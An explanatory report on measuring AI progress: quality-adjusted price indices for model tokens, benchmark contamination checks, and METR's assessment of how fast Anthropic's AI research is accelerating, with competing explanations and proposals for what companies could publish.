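A hedonic index adjusts for quality by estimating how much more buyers pay for a better product. Suppose that in January a model with a capability of 1 costs $10 and each extra unit of capability doubles the price, so a model with a capability of 2 costs $20. By December, companies sell new models with a capability of 2 for $10. The prices of existing models haven't changed, so a matched-model index stays the same, but the hedonic index has fallen by half.

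Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied both methods to prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu first combined scores on 64 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, much as Epoch AI does for the ECI, and then fitted

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ_t

The month effect δ_t shows how prices change at constant capability. The coefficient β is the price gradient, or how steeply prices rise with capability. Zhu re-estimated the equation in overlapping 13-month windows because the gradient changed over time.

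The matched-model index fell by a factor of about 1.07 a year (0.07 log points), while the hedonic index fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year (0.51 log points, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, and the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models.

The index fell in steps. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini together account for most of the September drop. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Because the decline was so uneven, its rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

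The first version of the paper reported a faster fall in prices, 0.73 log points a year compared with 0.10 for matched models. It included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply that month, but the median change among models with prices in both July and August was zero. The drop came from the change of source, so Zhu now ends the series in July.

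### The seller's price and the buyer's price

AI companies charge by the token, but buyers care about the cost of a finished task. The price per token can fall while the cost per task rises, if newer models use many more tokens. The opposite happened with two OpenAI models that Epoch AI compared, which each solved about 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell by a factor of about three, even though GPT-5.2's tokens were roughly three times as expensive.

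The first version of Zhu's paper reported that the price buyers pay for a finished task had stopped falling, but the revised version withdraws this claim. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in July and August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Three ways of calculating the trend now give yearly rises of 0.31 and 0.79 log points and a fall of 0.48. All three uncertainty intervals include zero, so the data can't show whether the price rose or fell.

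### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | since 2023 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best combinations of score and cost, per test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, for open-weight models and after removing chip costs | April 2024 to November 2025 | about 3 |
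| Zhu | All models, adjusted for quality, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu | Each model's own price, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

One reason for the differences is that Roodman follows the cheapest option, while Zhu's index gives every listing the same weight, including old models that few people still use. One cheap release can cut the lowest price tenfold but hardly change an average over hundreds of listings. Buyers' actual choices fall somewhere between these two approaches, since buyers tend to move to better offers. Zhu could weight prices by use for only 56 models, on one marketplace in 2025. With a simpler version of the hedonic method, the quality-adjusted prices of these models fell by a factor of 7 per year without weights and about 22 with them. The sample is small, but these rates are much closer to Roodman's.

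Looking only at the cheapest models doesn't close the gap by itself. Zhu also found that the lowest price per token among models better than the median model of January 2025 fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year. For models better than three quarters of those on sale that month, it fell by a factor of 2.3. These levels of performance were not new, and older levels get cheaper more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

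The unit of measurement probably matters as well. Roodman's cheapest option can be a model that answers in fewer tokens, or the same model set to reason less, and the price per token doesn't reflect either saving. Zhu could not test how much this contributes because token-use data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's lowest costs over the same months.

Roodman's earlier starting date is a less convincing explanation. Zhu cites a quality-adjusted OECD price index that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of about 2.4 a year, although the index also covers systems for images and other media.

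### When suspect benchmarks change the rate

Zhu also checked whether the benchmarks behind the capability measure were sound enough to use. Ten of them, called anchors, link older models to newer ones. To look for contamination, Zhu checked whether models from different release years do better or worse on an anchor than their other results suggest. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed this pattern. Leaked questions could explain it, but so could other differences between models from different years. Comparing models released before and after each benchmark appeared would be a more direct test, but this is impossible for seven of the ten anchors because nearly every model in the data is newer than the benchmark.

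Zhu then removed the six suspect anchors and estimated everything again. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. The estimated rate of price decline changed much more, though how much depends on how one handles uncertainty in the capability scores.

| Treatment of uncertain scores | Yearly factor, all ten anchors | Yearly factor, without the suspect six |
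|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible scores for each model (the method Zhu chose in advance) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Shrink uncertain scores towards the average | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Use the best estimate as if it were exact | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In the first version of the paper, the shift was 0.49 log points a year. In the revision, it is 0.51 with the best estimates, 0.40 with the shrunken scores, and 0.17 with the method chosen in advance. The interval for the last figure includes zero, so the effect is not established under Zhu's original plan. Zhu doesn't know which of the three methods is right, but the one chosen in advance is known to make the link between capability and price look weaker than it is.

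Removing the anchors changed the rate because it changed the distances between models. With the best estimates, one standard deviation of capability multiplied the price by about 2.7 before the change and by 1.6 after it. The average model on sale improved by about the same number of standard deviations either way, but each one now raised the price by less. In the invented example above, the $10 model with a capability of 2 would have counted as a smaller price cut if buyers had paid less for capability in January. Capability scores can therefore rank models almost perfectly and still give the wrong rate of progress, a weakness critics also see in general capability scales.

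Roodman's method mostly avoids this problem because it only checks whether a model reaches a given score. But leaked questions or narrow tuning can still lift a cheap model over that threshold. Epoch AI warns that small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so part of the fast fall in cost may not carry over to other work. All three studies also rely on GPQA Diamond, so a flaw in that test could affect all of them. It was Roodman's main test and Gundlach's largest sample, and Zhu used it to fix the capability scale.

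### Abilities with no earlier price

Like other measures of catch-up progress, a price trend can start only once some model can do the task. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $19,000, but if no earlier system could reach that score on any budget, there is no earlier price to compare it with. Epoch AI makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which lets models do some tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. The measured fall in price leaves out the advance that made the task possible, however important it was.

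Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Researchers can also hold cost constant and measure how much scores improve, which gives a result even for scores that no model had reached before. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the models with the best combinations of score and cost. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year overall, but only about twofold at constant cost. On the competition mathematics test, they rose about 13-fold overall and ninefold at constant cost. Higher spending on inference was therefore associated with about half of the progress on the science questions, on a logarithmic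 scale, and much less of the progress in mathematics.

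## Evidence from inside AI companies

Outsiders can see which models an AI company sells, what they cost and how they score, but they have to estimate almost everything else. For example, Epoch AI estimated from the disclosed electric power of OpenAI's data centres that the company had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch was less certain about Anthropic's capacity.

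The companies have most of the missing figures. They know how much compute each run used, including the post-training that outside records mostly leave out. They also know when their unreleased models were ready. Their records of failed experiments show how much research it took to find each method that worked. Their scaling curves are probably the most useful evidence. To compare this year's methods with last year's, a company may have to extend the old curve by, say, a factor of ten, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had to extend theirs by a factor of 100,000.

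AI companies publish very little internal evidence of how fast their software is progressing. The best so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was helping. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not otherwise pay it. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

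METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the single capability score inferred from many benchmarks. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's program. Its version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's internal ones. The public and internal results overlap little, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other ways, such as by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects the uncertainty.

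Including newer, unreleased internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's earlier figures of 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points after it, though the ratio depends on where one puts the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had not otherwise changed. The newer internal models make that harder to believe.

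The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make its trend more reliable.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

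### From an acceleration to a yearly rate

METR's figures compare two periods and do not give a yearly rate for software, but one can estimate it roughly using numbers from other sources. Suppose that software had been improving sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated for recent models, and that training compute was growing fivefold. Effective compute then grew 30-fold a year. The index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so if the index grows twice as fast, effective compute grows by a factor of 30 × 30, or 900, a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, software must improve 180-fold a year.

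| Growth of the index, relative to the earlier rate | Effective compute, factor a year | Software, factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 42 | about 8 |
| 1.4 | about 120 | about 23 |
| 1.9 | about 640 | about 130 |
| 2.9 | about 19,000 | about 3,800 |

All four ratios come from METR's assessment, yet the values in the last column vary by a factor of more than 400. The higher rates also seem too large to take literally as savings in training compute. Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning on tasks like those in the tests, and no one could reproduce that part by scaling up the old methods.

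Anthropic has its own estimates of algorithmic progress, and METR saw them. They might have made this calculation unnecessary, but Anthropic redacted them.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made them because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

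Publishing the redacted evidence would have let readers judge the interpretations for themselves, but it might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

Bot Mutiny lists some other problems that METR disclosed. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

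The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. The company reaches it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher, Brinsa reports. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

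METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the company was above or below 2.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

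METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

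Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's findings and estimates how much faster researchers would have to be working. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Training compute kept growing as before, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of 2 to double the overall pace. She estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI's share is uncertain.

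Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour becomes more productive, progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the speed of software progress would then take four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten times. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day. If better models make researchers faster still, the acceleration could compound, and by her naive extrapolation it would lead to superintelligence within a year.

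The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumed speed-up in overall progress. Suppose overall progress sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's figure with all developers included, and software and training compute had contributed equally to progress before the speed-up. Software progress would then have to speed up by a factor of 1.8, which would take only about 3.2 times as much labour.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. The best score on the public index began to increase 90% faster in April 2024, a change Epoch AI roughly connects with the rise of reasoning models. AI could do little research at the time, so new methods can nearly double the pace without its help.

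In a hypothetical example, two companies gain 10 points a year with their old methods and 20 with reasoning training. One switches in 2024 and the other in late 2025. A comparison of growth before and after October 2025 would show that the second company doubled its pace while the first stayed the same. METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation, as does its warning that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

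If the explanation is right, Anthropic's growth should settle near that of its competitors instead of continuing to speed up. It may also slow when compute for reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than total compute. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the industry will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. That is evidence against a fluke, but a company that adopted a better method late could also grow faster for a year or more.

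### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but thinks METR gives it too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

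software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive. Researchers then have more ideas to test, which makes extra compute more valuable. If the price of compute stays the same, the company gains by buying more until experiment compute has also grown K-fold. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. If K is 2, the labour alone gives a factor of 1.46, the compute alone gives 1.37, and together they give 2.

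On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this gain and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 0.55 × 80% = 44% for AI and 0.45 × 80% = 36% for compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

The split assumes that the price of compute stays constant and that the company adjusts quickly. Neither is certain, since to get more compute Anthropic has to buy chips or take them away from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a company that constantly reconsiders how to use its chips would adjust so slowly. Some of the staff METR interviewed also mentioned compute,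 and one said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks.

Steady growth in compute would not explain an acceleration. Compute for experiments would have to have grown faster after October 2025, and the public figures can't show whether it did. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't separate experiments from other uses.

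METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the higher productivity, and it seems reasonable to credit AI with the gains from both. But a government that wanted to know how much a limit on experiment compute would slow research would need Tadepalli's split. His figures suggest that such a limit could prevent a large part of the acceleration even if AI kept improving.

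### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

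The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both this statement and the October report could be true, although they seem to conflict. If new ideas get harder to find each year, a company needs more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply much of that extra research without making the trend steeper.

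Google DeepMind's index is also private, and an interview remark without a number is weak evidence. Still, a leading company uses AI for most of its code and sees no acceleration, which is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's 1.9 figure to the whole industry.

### Lines of code

Anthropic reports that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Merging means adding finished code to the company's shared programs. In *When AI builds itself*, the company warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates how much AI has raised productivity.

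In a July note, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with code. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much research.

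Kwa's calculations show that the answer hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Code written per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Total research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
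| 3 (good substitutes) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that other work when coding gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free up a lot of their time. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same amount of code.

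The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a 2025 experiment by METR, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa divides Anthropic's figure by the central estimate of 1.83, which leaves a 4.4-fold increase. After a further adjustment because AI speeds up unimportant code the most, the estimated increase in research output is a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or write it because using AI is fun. But code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so longer code probably explains little of the later rise.

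Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree. This is far below Cotra's 10, but it covers an earlier period and counts only help with coding. Under Greenblatt's equation, 2.5 times the labour with no extra compute for experiments speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.7. If Anthropic also increased its experiment compute 2.5-fold, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, software progress would speed up by a factor of 2.5, which is at the lower end of what Cotra thinks is needed to double overall progress. Kwa's estimate therefore fits METR's result better if compute for experiments grew too.

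### Asking the staff

Staff surveys give much higher numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a median fourfold increase in output. Informal polls that October, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, averaged about 12. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and two rough estimates can easily be close by chance.

People seem to mean different things by such answers. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Someone who finishes three times as many tasks may have added mostly tasks that were not worth doing before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter meaning for the fourfold figure. AI would have to help as much as if every technical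 employee could fit four hours of work into each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Its author thinks it very unlikely that AI helps this much.

People can also mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, and the tools were worse, so people may not make the same error today. But nobody has shown that self-reports have become accurate.

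METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Among other problems, the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which can matter in a small survey. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. These changes would make the survey more informative, but it would still measure what staff believe about their own work. Staff can also run experiments faster without making more progress, because the experiments may fail.

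### What companies could publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measurements: how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators check such figures.

Researchers could use the compute figures to test Tadepalli's argument directly if the figures separated experiments from final training runs and covered the period before October 2025. The share of research done by AI is less useful for estimating the rate of progress because, as Google DeepMind's case shows, AI can do a lot of the work while progress continues at its old pace.

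Better data on productivity would also help. Kwa wants companies to measure the quality of code as well as its quantity, and to report how researchers divide their time. METR could not run another randomised experiment because developers were so reluctant to work without AI. A company could avoid that problem by randomly assigning teams either its newest model or the previous one for a month, then comparing what they achieved.

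None of Anthropic's three measurements is a rate of software progress. To provide one, a company could publish how much compute its year-old methods would need to match its current ones. It should make this comparison at the size of last year's largest training run and again at the size of this year's, because Davidson has shown that the two can give different answers. It should also say which scores it used, how far it had to extrapolate the curve for the old methods, and whether it counted post-training and distillation. An outside evaluator could check the runs without publishing the methods.

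McCandlish argues that the details METR saw are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a strong objection to publishing the methods, but a weaker one to publishing a single ratio after a year's delay. Competitors might still learn from the ratio that large gains were possible, but forecasters would gain a measured rate from a frontier company.
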